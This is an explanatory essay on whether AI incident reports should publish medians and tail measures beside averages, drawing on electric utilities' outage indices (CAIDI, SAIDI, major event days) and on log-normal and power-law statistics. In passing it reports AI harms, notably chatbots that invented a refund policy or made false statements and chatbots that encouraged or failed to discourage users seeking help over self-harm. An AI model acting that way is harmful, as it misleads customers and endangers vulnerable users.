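# Averages, Medians and Tail Measures in AI Incident Reports

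## The claim and the statistics it involves

An AI incident report describes events in which artificial intelligence did harm or came close to it, such as when an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy or an algorithm helps to label innocent families as tax cheats. Governments, insurers and researchers want to know whether such harm is getting worse, so they have to summarize many different events in a few numbers. The most familiar of these is the average, but it is well known that an average can look mild when a few events do most of the damage. Electric utilities have this problem with CAIDI, their index of the average length of a customer's power outage, which can combine half-hour interruptions with blackouts that last for days. The claim is that AI incident reports conceal severe harm in the same way, and should print medians and tail measures (statistics that describe the largest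 values) beside their averages.

### Ten incidents

Suppose ten AI incidents happen in a year. Nine cost $1,000 each and the tenth costs $1 million, for a total of $1,009,000. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of incidents, is $100,900. The median, which is the middle value when the costs are sorted (or the midpoint of the two middle values when the number of incidents is even), is $1,000.

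The mean, $100,900, is about a hundred times too high for nine of the incidents and about ten times too low for the other. The median, $1,000, is exactly what each of the nine cost, but it would be the same if the tenth had cost $10 million or $1,000. The total gives the cost for the year but doesn't show that a single incident accounted for 99% of it.

Two other imaginary years show how much each figure leaves open.

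| | Nine at $1,000, one at $1 million | Ten at $100,900 | Ten at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1,009,000 | $1,009,000 | $10,000 |
| Mean | $100,900 | $100,900 | $1,000 |
| Median | $1,000 | $100,900 | $1,000 |
| Largest incident | $1,000,000 | $100,900 | $1,000 |
| Incidents above $500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first year has the same total and mean as the second and the same median as the third, but its values in the bottom two rows differ from those of both.

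The last row is an exceedance count, the number of incidents above a stated size. The count depends heavily on the size chosen. If the threshold is $50,000 instead of $500,000, the counts become one, ten and zero, and the second year looks ten times worse than the first.

A percentile is the value that a given percentage of the data fall at or below, so the median is the 50th percentile. High percentiles, such as the 90th or the 99th, describe the tail, but with few incidents they can vary widely with the method of calculation. Under one common rule, the 90th percentile of the first year is $1,000, because nine incidents in ten cost that or less. Under the interpolation that spreadsheets commonly use, it is $100,900. Another tail measure, the mean of the worst cases, averages only the values beyond a chosen percentile. For the worst tenth of the first year, it is $1 million.

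A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, since one billionaire in a stadium can own more than everyone else there combined. Human height doesn't, since the tallest person adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height. A log-normal distribution is a skewed distribution of positive amounts whose logarithms follow a bell curve. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, drew 10,000 random numbers from one and got a mean of 1.677 and a median of 0.989. The skew alone made the mean about 70% higher than the median.

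### Three questions for one summary

A reader may want to know what a typical incident is like, how much harm there was in total, or how bad the worst cases are. Much of the disagreement over averages comes from treating these three questions as one.

The mean preserves the total harm. Multiplying $100,900 by ten gives the full $1,009,000, including the million-dollar event. But the mean does not show how that harm is spread across events.

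Health economists have long dealt with this, because a few very sick patients account for much of a hospital's costs. The usual advice for such lopsided data is to report the median. Yet *Has increased clinical experience with methotrexate reduced the direct costs*, a study of treatments for ectopic pregnancy, used the mean as well, on the ground that only a mean links the cost per patient to the overall budget. *The Hospitalization Cost of Pediatric Staphylococcus aureus Bacteremia* did the same because a mean reflects every patient, including the expensive ones, and lets others work out a total. A review of the field, *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, recommended both figures, the median for readers who want the expected cost of an individual patient and the mean for those who set budgets.

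The same distinction applies to AI incidents. A fund that had to compensate every victim would need the mean. Someone who wanted to know what usually happens when a chatbot goes wrong would do better with the median. A regulator worried about a disaster would learn little from either and would want a tail measure.

"Typical" is less precise than it seems. For skewed data such as the log-normal sample, NIST says there is no obvious answer to whether the mean or the median is the more meaningful measure of a typical value. It firmly favours the median only for data with extreme values in the tails.

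### What counts as one incident, and how bad it was

People don't all agree on what counts as an AI incident, and not every AI incident has a monetary cost. Both problems affect the arithmetic, and the example of the ten-incident year assumed away both.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm to people, property or the environment. This definition follows Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the rulebook of a public archive of press reports and other documents about such events. The archive records allegations without assessing whether they are true. Its definition includes near harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice and a bank employee steps in just before the victim sends the money. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires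 actual harm in its definition and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard" (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same division across the field and listed it among the unresolved questions.

The choice affects the mean and the median. Adding ninety near misses with no losses to the ten incidents above lowers the mean from $100,900 to $10,090 and the median to zero. The total loss and the number of incidents above $500,000 stay the same.

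A second difficulty is deciding where one incident stops and the next begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the tension between recording the scandal as one event and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident. Suppose the million-dollar incident consisted of 1,000 people who lost $1,000 each, and an editor gave each of them a separate entry. The year would then have 1,009 incidents, and the mean, median and largest value would all be $1,000, so the heavy tail would disappear even though the losses were the same.

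Severity means how much harm one incident did. It can be an amount, such as deaths, dollars or minutes, or a rating on an ordered scale. Ratings are easier to obtain. In the OECD's form, Perset and colleagues made a severity rating compulsory, from "hazard" to "disaster", and asked for amounts such as economic losses or deaths only "if applicable". MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate the archive's incidents, has thirteen categories of harm with five levels each, from Negligible to Catastrophic. These scales are ordinal, which means their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

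*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which can be measured by the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held. The paper points out that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often use ends badly. It estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that in 2.4 million of them the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. For 2025 the estimates were about 12 million and 4 million. Harmful conversations rose by two thirds while their share fell from 60% to a third. The estimates are rough, since Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate from OpenAI's figures for its own users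 to cover every other chatbot, but they show how a count and a rate can move in opposite directions.

Exposure also gives a second kind of average. If the ten incidents arose from 10 million conversations, the mean harm is $100,900 per incident and about ten cents per conversation. Both means are calculated from the same total of about $1 million, and neither shows that one event accounts for nearly all of it.

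### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case against averages in AI incident reports runs as follows.

1. A mean misdescribes heavy-tailed data.
2. The harms that AI does are heavy-tailed.
3. AI incident reports rely on averages.
4. Medians and tail measures would correct the distortion.

Premise 1 is a general statistical claim that doesn't depend on anything about AI. NIST states a version of it, explaining that extreme values in the tails distort the mean but not the median, because the median depends only on rank. *Beyond the average*, a guide for clinical researchers, likewise warns that extreme values can make a mean misleading. Both sources discuss the mean as a guide to the centre of the data, so they address the question about typical incidents, not the one about totals.

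Premise 2 is a claim about the world, and it particularly matters to insurers because a heavy tail makes cover expensive or impossible to sell. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that if little effort goes into controlling the tail, losses from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) "could become heavy-tailed", with rare, severe events dominating the expected loss. They think the largest losses are already growing, from the 2022 case in which Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist to a 2025 lawsuit over false statements by Google's AI search feature, which allegedly cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also estimate, from data they call noisy, that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. With both trends together, an average could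 reassure people while the worst cases grew. Many of the authors work in insurance, an industry that studies tail risk and sells protection against it.

Premise 3 concerns what the people who compile incident reports publish. The argument works only if they rely on a mean, such as the average cost per incident or the average severity rating. A plain count of incidents is not a mean, though it can obscure severe harm in a related way. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025 Negligible or Minor and only three Substantial. The number of incidents had levelled off. Giving severe incidents more weight produced a slight upward trend, but the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.078, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about eight times in a hundred). The paper warns that trends based on counts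 may understate changes in risk.

Premise 4 contains two remedies for the preceding complaint, and one could accept either without the other. In the ten-incident year, using the median instead of the mean lowers the reported figure from $100,900 to $1,000, which makes the year look milder. Adding the exceedance count shows that one incident passed $500,000, which makes the year look worse.

The first two premises imply only that a mean would misdescribe AI harm if somebody published one. The third adds that somebody does publish one. Without it, the complaint would apply to nobody, even if the reasoning about heavy tails were sound.

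All four statistics assume that AI harms can go on one scale, which was easy to miss in the example because every loss was in dollars. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an introduction to its definitions, notes that some aspects of harm, such as financial loss or the number of people affected, may be quantifiable, while others, such as damage to a reputation, may be harder to quantify. If a wrongful arrest replaced the million-dollar incident, the year would have no total or mean until someone decided what an arrest is worth in dollars. A median or an exceedance count needs only an order from bad to worse, but someone still has to decide whether the arrest was worse than a $1,000 loss, or a $100,000 one. Utilities avoid this problem when they add up outages because they count them all in customer-minutes, where one customer-minute is one customer without power for one minute.

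## How CAIDI and related indices average power outages

CAIDI is one of three indices that most utilities publish, all calculated from counts of customers and customer-minutes. IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, gives the usual definitions in a guide called Standard 1366 (IEEE, 2012). It has since issued a newer edition (IEEE, 2022).

- SAIFI (System Average Interruption Frequency Index) = customers interrupted ÷ customers served
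- SAIDI (System Average Interruption Duration Index) = customer-minutes of interruption ÷ customers served
- CAIDI (Customer Average Interruption Duration Index) = customer-minutes of interruption ÷ customers interrupted

A "customer" is a metered connection with an active account, so a flat and a factory count the same. A customer that loses power three times in a year counts three times among the customers interrupted. Interruptions of five minutes or less don't count.

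SAIDI and SAIFI have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second:

CAIDI = SAIDI ÷ SAIFI

SAIDI and SAIFI average over all customers, including those who had no outages, while CAIDI averages over interruptions and so weights each outage by the number of customers affected. IEEE's guide gives the example of a circuit with 2,000 customers and seven outages in a year. The longest outage lasted 267 minutes and affected 90 customers. The largest affected 1,500 customers and lasted 10 minutes. The seven outages caused 3,215 customer interruptions, for a SAIFI of 1.61. SAIDI was 86.1 minutes and CAIDI was 53.6 minutes. The plain average of the seven outage lengths is 78 minutes. CAIDI is lower because the 10-minute outage counts 1,500 times and the 267-minute one only 90 times. If the largest outage had also been the longest, the weighting would have raised CAIDI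 above the plain average.

CAIDI also depends on where one interruption stops and the next begins. In another of IEEE's examples, a fault cuts off 1,000 customers. The utility reconnects 800 of them within the hour, but they lose power again for 20 minutes, and the utility finishes the repair two hours after the fault. The average customer spends 80.5 minutes without power, but CAIDI is only 44.7 minutes, because each of those 800 customers counts as having two shorter interruptions.

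### A utility with fifty very long interruptions

Suppose a utility serves 10,000 customers and has 5,000 customer interruptions in a year. Of these, 4,950 last 60 minutes and 50 last 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. The short ones add up to 297,000 customer-minutes and the long ones to 250,000. CAIDI is 547,000 ÷ 5,000, or 109.4 minutes. The median interruption is 60 minutes, and the long interruptions, 1% of the total, make up 46% of the customer-minutes.

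Now suppose the utility trims its trees and thereby prevents 2,500 of the short interruptions. Everything else stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SAIFI (interruptions per customer) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SAIDI (minutes per customer) | 54.7 | 39.7 |
| CAIDI (minutes per interruption) | 109.4 | 158.8 |
| Median interruption (minutes) | 60 | 60 |
| Share of customer-minutes from the 50 long interruptions | 46% | 63% |

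CAIDI rises by 45% even though 2,500 interruptions are prevented and nobody is worse off. This happens because SAIFI, the denominator of CAIDI, halves while SAIDI, the numerator, falls by only 27%. Preventing any interruption shorter than the current average raises the average.

This happens in practice. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects the indices from utilities, and EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* has figures for 2023 and 2024. In South Dakota, with major storms and similar events excluded, SAIFI fell from 0.894 to 0.72 and SAIDI edged down from 63.2 to 62.1 minutes. CAIDI rose from 70.8 to 86.2. Florida and the District of Columbia had the same pattern, with smaller rises in CAIDI. (Some customers in these places may well have had a worse year, which statewide averages can't rule out.)

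Hawaii had the opposite and more worrying result. On the same basis, its SAIDI rose by half, from 148.6 to 225.6 minutes, but the frequency of interruptions rose even more, so CAIDI fell slightly, from 106.3 to 103.5. Anyone who followed only CAIDI would have thought that service had improved. Small (2026) writes in *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics*, a consultancy paper, that the risk of misreading CAIDI was serious enough for IEEE to add an annex about it to the 2022 edition of its guide.

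An average cost per AI incident would behave in the same way, and would rise if developers fixed only the trivial failures.

### Major event days

A single hurricane can affect these indices more than months of ordinary faults. IEEE (2004) therefore introduced a method for separating the worst days from the rest, so that utilities could study those days on their own and see trends in daily operation that storms would otherwise hide.

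1. Collect the SAIDI of every day for the past five years, leaving out days without interruptions.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each value.
3. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithms.
4. Set the threshold at exp(mean + 2.5 × standard deviation).
5. In the following year, classify every day with a SAIDI above the threshold as a major event day.

An interruption that runs for several days counts entirely towards the day on which it began.

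IEEE illustrates the method with only a month of data, to save space. The logarithms have a mean of −0.555 and a standard deviation of 1.90, so the threshold is exp(4.20), or 66.69 minutes. The median day in that month has a SAIDI of little more than half a minute, so a day's SAIDI must be over a hundred times the median to qualify as a major event day. In the next month, one day reaches 237.49 minutes and no other exceeds 9. SAIDI for that month is 287.35 minutes with the major event day and 49.86 without it. The data are artificial, and IEEE inserted the bad day on purpose, but they show how much a single day can add to a monthly total.

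The multiplier of 2.5 depends on the assumption that daily SAIDI is log-normal, meaning that its logarithms follow a bell curve. About 0.6% of values on a bell curve lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so under this assumption the method should pick out 2.3 days in an average year. If daily SAIDI isn't log-normal, a utility can still calculate the threshold, but it has no reason to expect any particular number of days above it.

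The actual number of major event days varies widely. In a report to the Kentucky regulator for the utility Inter-County Energy, Graham (2009) gave a threshold of 12.3 minutes and four major event days in 2008. *Motion in Compliance* (2025), a regulatory filing in Puerto Rico, counts 37 such days in the fiscal year of Hurricane Fiona. It warns against comparing the next year's SAIDI with that year's, because the earlier figure leaves out so much. When a count is far above 2.3 days, IEEE attributes the extra days to causes outside the random process that normally governs outages.

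In *Major event day segmentation*, Billinton and Acharya (2006) objected that one cannot automatically assume a utility's daily index is log-normal. IEEE's 2004 procedure did not make this a condition of using the method, but the 2012 version requires the logarithms to closely resemble a normal distribution. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, describe the log-normal shape as typical of daily SAIDI, so the assumption seems a fair approximation for many utilities, though each would have to check its own data.

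Catastrophes cause a further problem, because a hurricane stays in the five years of data and raises the threshold for later storms. IEEE considers the effect on reported trends relatively minor. It looked for an objective way to remove catastrophic days but didn't find one that suited every utility, and some of the methods it tried labelled far too many days as catastrophic. In *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method*, Eto, LaCommare and colleagues (2016) tested several modifications and found that each made SAIDI without major events steadier from year to year at some utilities and more erratic at others, sometimes dramatically so.

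### How long single outages last

The log-normal assumption in Standard 1366 applies to daily SAIDI, not to the length of individual outages, which CAIDI averages. Daily SAIDI combines how many outages begin on a day, how many customers each one affects and how long each lasts, so it could be log-normal even if outage lengths were not.

Kancherla and Dobson (2018), in *Heavy-tailed Transmission Line Restoration Times Observed in Utility Data*, studied 5,594 individual outages on high-voltage transmission lines, taken from 14 years of records at one large North American utility. They excluded planned outages and those that lasted zero minutes. Engineers often assume that repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which very long repairs are extremely rare, but that distribution didn't fit the data at all. A log-normal distribution came closer, though it still predicted fewer very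 long outages than occurred.

The tail looked more like a power law with a slope of 0.84, meaning that the share of outages longer than t minutes falls in proportion to t^−0.84. The share drops to about a seventh for every tenfold increase in t. The mean restoration time was 907 minutes, or about 15 hours. Even with fourteen years of records from a large utility, the 95% confidence interval for the mean ran from 191 to 1,625 minutes, or about 3 to 27 hours.

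A power-law tail with a slope of 1 or less has an infinite mean, so Kancherla and Dobson are mistaken when they write that the mean would be "large but finite" if this tail went on forever. Ahmad and Dobson state the rule correctly in their later paper, which also reports heavy tails in the cost of outage events at five utilities.

CAIDI doesn't use these restoration times, because transmission lines carry power in bulk and one can be out of service without any customer losing electricity. The study also covers only one utility. It shows that repair times on a power grid can have a heavier tail than the log-normal, but it doesn't measure the tail of customers' interruptions.

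### Whether CAIDI understates long outages

The criticism that CAIDI makes long outages look mild can mean three different things, only one of which is about averaging.

One complaint is that the published figure leaves out major events. This can make an enormous difference, as EIA's data for 2024 show.

| 2024 | US, all events | US, without major events | South Carolina, all events | South Carolina, without major events |
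|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIDI (minutes) | 611.3 | 126.0 | 3,136.5 | 117.8 |
| SAIFI | 1.521 | 1.043 | 2.365 | 1.207 |
| CAIDI (minutes) | 401.9 | 120.8 | 1,326.3 | 97.6 |

Hurricane Helene cut off power to at least 1.2 million customers in South Carolina in September 2024. Customers there spent more time without power that year than those in any other state, but with major events excluded, the state's SAIDI and CAIDI were both better than the national average. Subtracting the figures that exclude major events from those that include them gives a rough average of 43 hours for interruptions during major events. Other interruptions lasted a little over an hour and a half on average. The CAIDI for all events, about 22 hours, averages both kinds of interruption together.

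Major events accounted for 80% of the hours without power in the United States in 2024, according to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). They left the average customer without power for nearly nine hours, compared with nearly four hours a year over the previous decade. Other interruptions routinely total about two hours a year. A utility that published only indices excluding major events for 2024 would typically have left out most of the harm. This omission would result from the choice of data, so a median or a 99th percentile of the same data would also miss the hurricanes.

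Many utilities address this problem by publishing their indices both with and without major event days. Every utility in Indiana does so, according to the *2022 Reliability Report* (2023). The form that Graham filled in for Kentucky required the figures without major event days and made the others optional. Massachusetts has proposed that utilities report separate figures for ordinary days, major event days and all days together. However, utilities that don't use IEEE's method decide for themselves what counts as a major event, so EIA's national figures mix different definitions.

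Routine outages can account for more lost hours than major events do. Customers in Puerto Rico lost an average of 36 hours of power in 2025 to outages not caused by major events, according to EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026). Major events added another 23 hours.

Even with every event included, CAIDI can be a poor measure of how bad a storm was. Graham's four major event days nearly doubled the Kentucky utility's SAIDI, from 96.7 to 182.9 minutes, but raised its CAIDI only from 78.0 to 88.8. Many more customers lost power on those days, but their average interruption, calculated by subtraction, was about 105 minutes, not much longer than the 78.0 minutes on other days.

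Another complaint is that customer-minutes may not reflect cost. CAIDI and SAIDI treat one customer's outage of 5,000 minutes as equal to about 83 one-hour outages. Ericson, Cox and colleagues (2022) note in *Exceedance Probabilities and Recurrence Intervals for Extended Power Outages* that costs can vary nonlinearly with duration. In the example of the 10,000 customers, the 50 long interruptions cause 46% of the harm if cost is proportional to time, almost 99% if cost rises with the square of time, and 1% if every interruption costs the same regardless of length, as when a brief power cut ruins a factory's batch. So CAIDI could understate or overstate the burden of long outages, depending on how cost grows. Fixing this would require better information about cost, not just a different summary of the same minutes.

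The remaining complaint, the only one about averaging, is that CAIDI doesn't show how concentrated the harm was. CAIDI would have been the same if every interruption had lasted 109.4 minutes and no one had gone days without power, just as the average for the ten AI incidents would have been the same if the harm had been spread evenly.

The year's CAIDI of 109.4 minutes is higher than 99% of the interruptions it summarizes, so it is odd to say that it understates them. The median is only 60 minutes, which makes the year look even milder. The gap is wider in IEEE's example of the seven outages, where CAIDI is 53.6 minutes and the median customer interruption is 10.

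### Customers with repeated or very long interruptions

IEEE's guide says that relying on averages leads to "loss of detail that could be critical to decision making", and it defines two kinds of index that count the worst-served customers.

- CEMI (Customers Experiencing Multiple Interruptions) is the share of customers with at least a given number of interruptions in the year.
- CELID (Customers Experiencing Long Interruption Durations) is the share of customers without power for at least a given time, either in a single interruption or over the whole year.

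Both are the number of customers above a threshold divided by the number of customers served. In IEEE's seven-outage example, only the 267-minute outage lasted longer than four hours. It affected 90 of the 2,000 customers, so CELID for a single interruption of four hours is 4.5%.

Suppose the 50 long interruptions at the utility with 10,000 customers hit 50 different households. CELID at eight hours is then 0.5%, both before and after the utility prevents the 2,500 short interruptions. Unlike CAIDI, it doesn't get worse when service improves. But it would also stay at 0.5% if those households had been without power for three weeks instead of three and a half days, because it counts every customer beyond the threshold equally. CEMI has the same limitation. As Small points out, cutting a customer's outages from ten to five doesn't change an index with a threshold of four.

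Utilities can get around this by using several thresholds. According to Small, Michigan utilities report CELID at 8, 24 and 48 hours, and New Mexico utilities report it at 12 and 24. Small counts about fifteen US jurisdictions that have adopted requirements to report some kind of customer-level measure. These measures need more detailed records than CAIDI does, because the utility has to track which customers lost power, how often and for how long. For the averages, an estimate of how many customers were downstream of a blown fuse is enough.

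Utilities also usually calculate CELID without major event days, according to Small, so the index covers long outages in ordinary weather but leaves out the longest ones. In South Carolina in 2024, a CELID calculated this way would have excluded the customers who lost power for days because of Helene.

Ericson and colleagues studied major outages, which CELID usually misses. They counted an outage as major if it affected at least 10,000 customers, and used public data for 2015 to 2021 to estimate how long customers were without power. About 50% of these customer outages lasted more than 12 hours, 36% more than a day, 3.5% more than five days and 1.3% more than a week. They caution that the longest durations are the least certain, because few events in the seven years lasted more than a week.

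## What a heavy tail does to a mean

The heavier the tail of the data, the worse the mean describes it. Two families of distributions, the log-normal and the power law, make this precise. IEEE's method assumes that a day's outage time is log-normal, while a power law more closely fit the longest transmission line repairs.

### Log-normal amounts

A log-normal distribution has two parameters, the mean of the logarithms (μ) and their standard deviation (σ). Changing μ multiplies every amount by the same factor, so only σ affects the skew. The formulas below use Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

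- Median = exp(μ)
- Mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)
- Share of events below the mean = Φ(σ/2)
- Share of the total from the largest 1% of events = Φ(σ − 2.326)

The third formula follows from the first two, because the logarithm of the mean is σ²/2 above μ, which is σ/2 standard deviations. For the fourth, the cut-off for the largest 1% of events is 2.326 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. Weighting each event by its size moves the curve up by σ standard deviations, so the cut-off is 2.326 − σ standard deviations above the new middle, and the share of the total beyond it is Φ(σ − 2.326).

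| σ | Mean ÷ median | Events below the mean | Share of total from the top 1% | Events needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 69% | 9% | 170 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 84% | 37% | 5,400 |
| 3 | 90 | 93% | 75% | 810,000 |

The last column gives the number of events needed for the standard error of the mean to fall to 10% of the true mean. The standard error is roughly how far a sample's mean tends to fall from the true mean. For a log-normal, the number of events needed is (exp(σ²) − 1) ÷ 0.01.

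NIST's 10,000 random numbers, with a mean about 70% above the median, are close to the first row. A mean like that is a little higher than a typical event, but it's easy to estimate and not wildly misleading. In the third row, the mean is 90 times the median and describes hardly any event. It is still finite, as it is for every log-normal, so a long enough record would estimate it accurately, but few records contain the 810,000 events needed.

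### Power-law tails and infinite means

In a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, the share of events larger than x is (x/m)^−α, where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail slope. If α is above 1, the mean is αm ÷ (α − 1), which Ahmad and Dobson use in their work on blackout cost. With a minimum loss of $1,000 and a slope of 1.5, the mean loss is $3,000.

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. We can see why by sorting the losses into bands, each ten times higher than the one before. When α is exactly 1, each band contains a tenth as many losses as the band below it, but the losses are ten times larger, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. There are infinitely many bands, so the sum is infinite.

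| Contribution to the mean from losses of | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $2,051 | $2,303 | $2,340 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | $649 | $2,303 | $3,708 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | $205 | $2,303 | $5,877 |
| All bands | $3,000 | infinite | infinite |

Each band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much as the one below it. When α is 1.5, that factor is about a third, so the contributions shrink quickly and their sum converges to $3,000. When α is 0.8, the factor is about 1.6, and the rarest losses contribute the most.

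Any actual record has a finite mean because it contains a finite number of finite losses. But if the underlying mean is infinite, the record's average tends to rise as the record gets longer. The largest of n losses is typically around m × n^(1/α), so at a slope of 0.8, a record with ten times as many losses tends to have a largest loss about 18 times as big. That one loss makes up much of the total, so the total also grows about 18-fold and the average loss nearly doubles. Someone comparing a ten-year average with a one-year average could easily conclude that losses were getting worse when the underlying risk hadn't changed.

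For slopes α between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the standard deviation is infinite, and the sample mean settles very slowly. With ordinary data, quadrupling the number of events, n, halves the typical error. With a power law in this range, the error shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−1/α), so halving it takes eight times as many events at a slope of 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many at a slope of 1.1.

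### Why a short record usually gives a low mean

Suppose ordinary accidents cost $1 million every year, and each year also has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 million. The true mean is $2 million a year. A ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, and its mean is then $1 million, half the true figure. If the record contains at least one catastrophe, its mean is $11 million or more, which is more than five times the true figure.

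The sample mean is unbiased, which means that its average over all the records that could have occurred equals the true mean. But people have only one record, and its mean will usually be too low. When a catastrophe occurs, the sample mean jumps and the risk seems to have risen sharply.

The same thing happens with a log-normal distribution. When σ = 3, the top 1% of events account for 75% of the expected total. A sample of 100 events has a 37% chance of including none from that top 1%, and in that case the sample mean averages only about a quarter of the true mean.

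### Large outages at five utilities

Real outage data are about as bad as these examples. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) analyses records from five US utilities, each covering 6 to 17 years. One dataset is from Muscatine Power and Water in Iowa, three cover parts of Massachusetts, and one is from an anonymous utility in the Northeast.

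They first grouped outages into events, so that a storm that causes hundreds of outages counts once. An event begins when an outage starts, and any later outage joins it if it starts before all the earlier ones have ended. One very slow repair could link unrelated faults, so the grouping rule caps every outage's duration at three hours. The size of an event, which is the SAIDI of that event alone, still uses the full durations.

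A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Ahmad and Dobson called an event large if it was beyond the point where the data began to follow such a line. This definition is broad, with a threshold between 0.02 and 0.3 minutes per customer, and large events made up from 7% to half of all events, depending on the utility.

| Utility | Tail slope α | Largest event (minutes per customer) | Large events per year | Large events needed, power law | Large events needed, log-normal |
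|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 820 | 134 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 288 | 74 | 370,000 | 420,000 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 654 | 66 | 65,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 345 | 57 | 110,000 | 7,700 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 16 | 40 | 18,000 | 800 |

Three of the slopes are below 1, so a power law with no upper limit would give those utilities an infinite mean. Utility 4's slope is close to 1. In the earlier work on blackout cost, Ahmad and Dobson estimated a slope of 1.00 for one utility, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.1. Ten years of records and 701 large events were not enough to determine whether the mean of the fitted power law was finite.

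No real blackout can be infinitely large, so in the 2026 paper Ahmad and Dobson cut the distributions off at 43,830 minutes per customer, equivalent to every customer losing power for a month. This makes the mean finite everywhere. They then calculated how many large events an index that adds up event sizes would need for its standard error to fall to 10%. The last two columns of the table give the results. At the rate large events occur, the power-law figures amount to about 450 to 5,000 years of records. An index that adds up the logarithms of the sizes needs only 200 events, or two to five years of records.

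Under the log-normal fit, utilities 4 and 5 would need far less data, about 135 and 20 years. Utility 1 would need about the same amount, and utility 2 slightly more. The choice of distribution therefore matters a good deal, and the data don't settle it. In statistical tests the power law was plausible for utilities 1, 2 and 5, and the log-normal for utilities 1 to 4. A direct comparison gave no strong reason to prefer either. But the most encouraging figure in the table, 800 events for utility 5, depends on the log-normal, which failed its test for that utility. Among the fits that passed, the smallest requirement is 7,700 events, still more than a century of records.

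The weakest point of the calculation is its assumed maximum, a month-long blackout. The largest event on record at utility 5 amounted to 16 minutes without power per customer, so the assumed maximum is about 2,800 times as large. Ahmad and Dobson admit that the extrapolation is uncertain but find it more reasonable than ignoring events larger than any seen so far, since the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet. That seems right, though a lower maximum would make the mean easier to estimate.

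*Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) describes a milder case. It measures each event at one northeastern utility by the number of outages it included. The tail's slope was 1.3. The largest event had 1,540 outages, and the assumed maximum was 5,000, only about three times as many. An index would need 1,090 large events, or about 12 years of data, without logarithms, but 199 events, or two years, with logarithms. The slope also varied by cause. It was 0.5 for events caused mainly by weather, 1.03 for those caused by trees and 2.5 for the rest, though the weather figure comes from just 29 events.

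In heavy-tailed data the largest event tends to dominate the sum, as a hurricane can dominate a year's SAIDI, but the largest value is no more stable than the mean. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system* (Dobson and Ekisheva, 2022) studied 352 events in which at least ten parts of the North American transmission network failed. A log-normal model typically fitted the restoration times within an event better than an exponential one. The time of the last repair, the obvious measure of an event's length, varied so much that Dobson and Ekisheva judged it unrepresentative of the recovery. Some repairs took up to a year, and the last one may make no difference to customers because the network has spare lines.

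### Recovery times in software

Software companies use a version of CAIDI called MTTR, the mean time to recovery (or repair, restore or resolve) after a failure. MTTR gives every incident equal weight, however many users it affected.

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports of software failures. Its first annual report covered 1,803 of them from 598 organizations, according to ITOps Times. The durations are heavily skewed. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that companies resolved 53% of the incidents within two hours, while a long tail of others took far longer.

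*Incident Metrics in SRE* (Davidovič, Google, 2021) tested whether MTTR could detect an improvement known to exist. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times to see how often each result occurs. The data came from three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to Nash's slides, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

1. Draw two random groups of incidents from the same company.
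2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%.
3. Compare the mean durations of the two groups.
4. Repeat many times.

According to the summary in *Measuring Incident Duration* (Benninghoff, 2025), MTTR did not reliably show the improvement in groups of roughly 50 to 300 incidents. MTTR could also appear to improve when Davidovič had changed nothing. The median and the 95th percentile didn't work well either.

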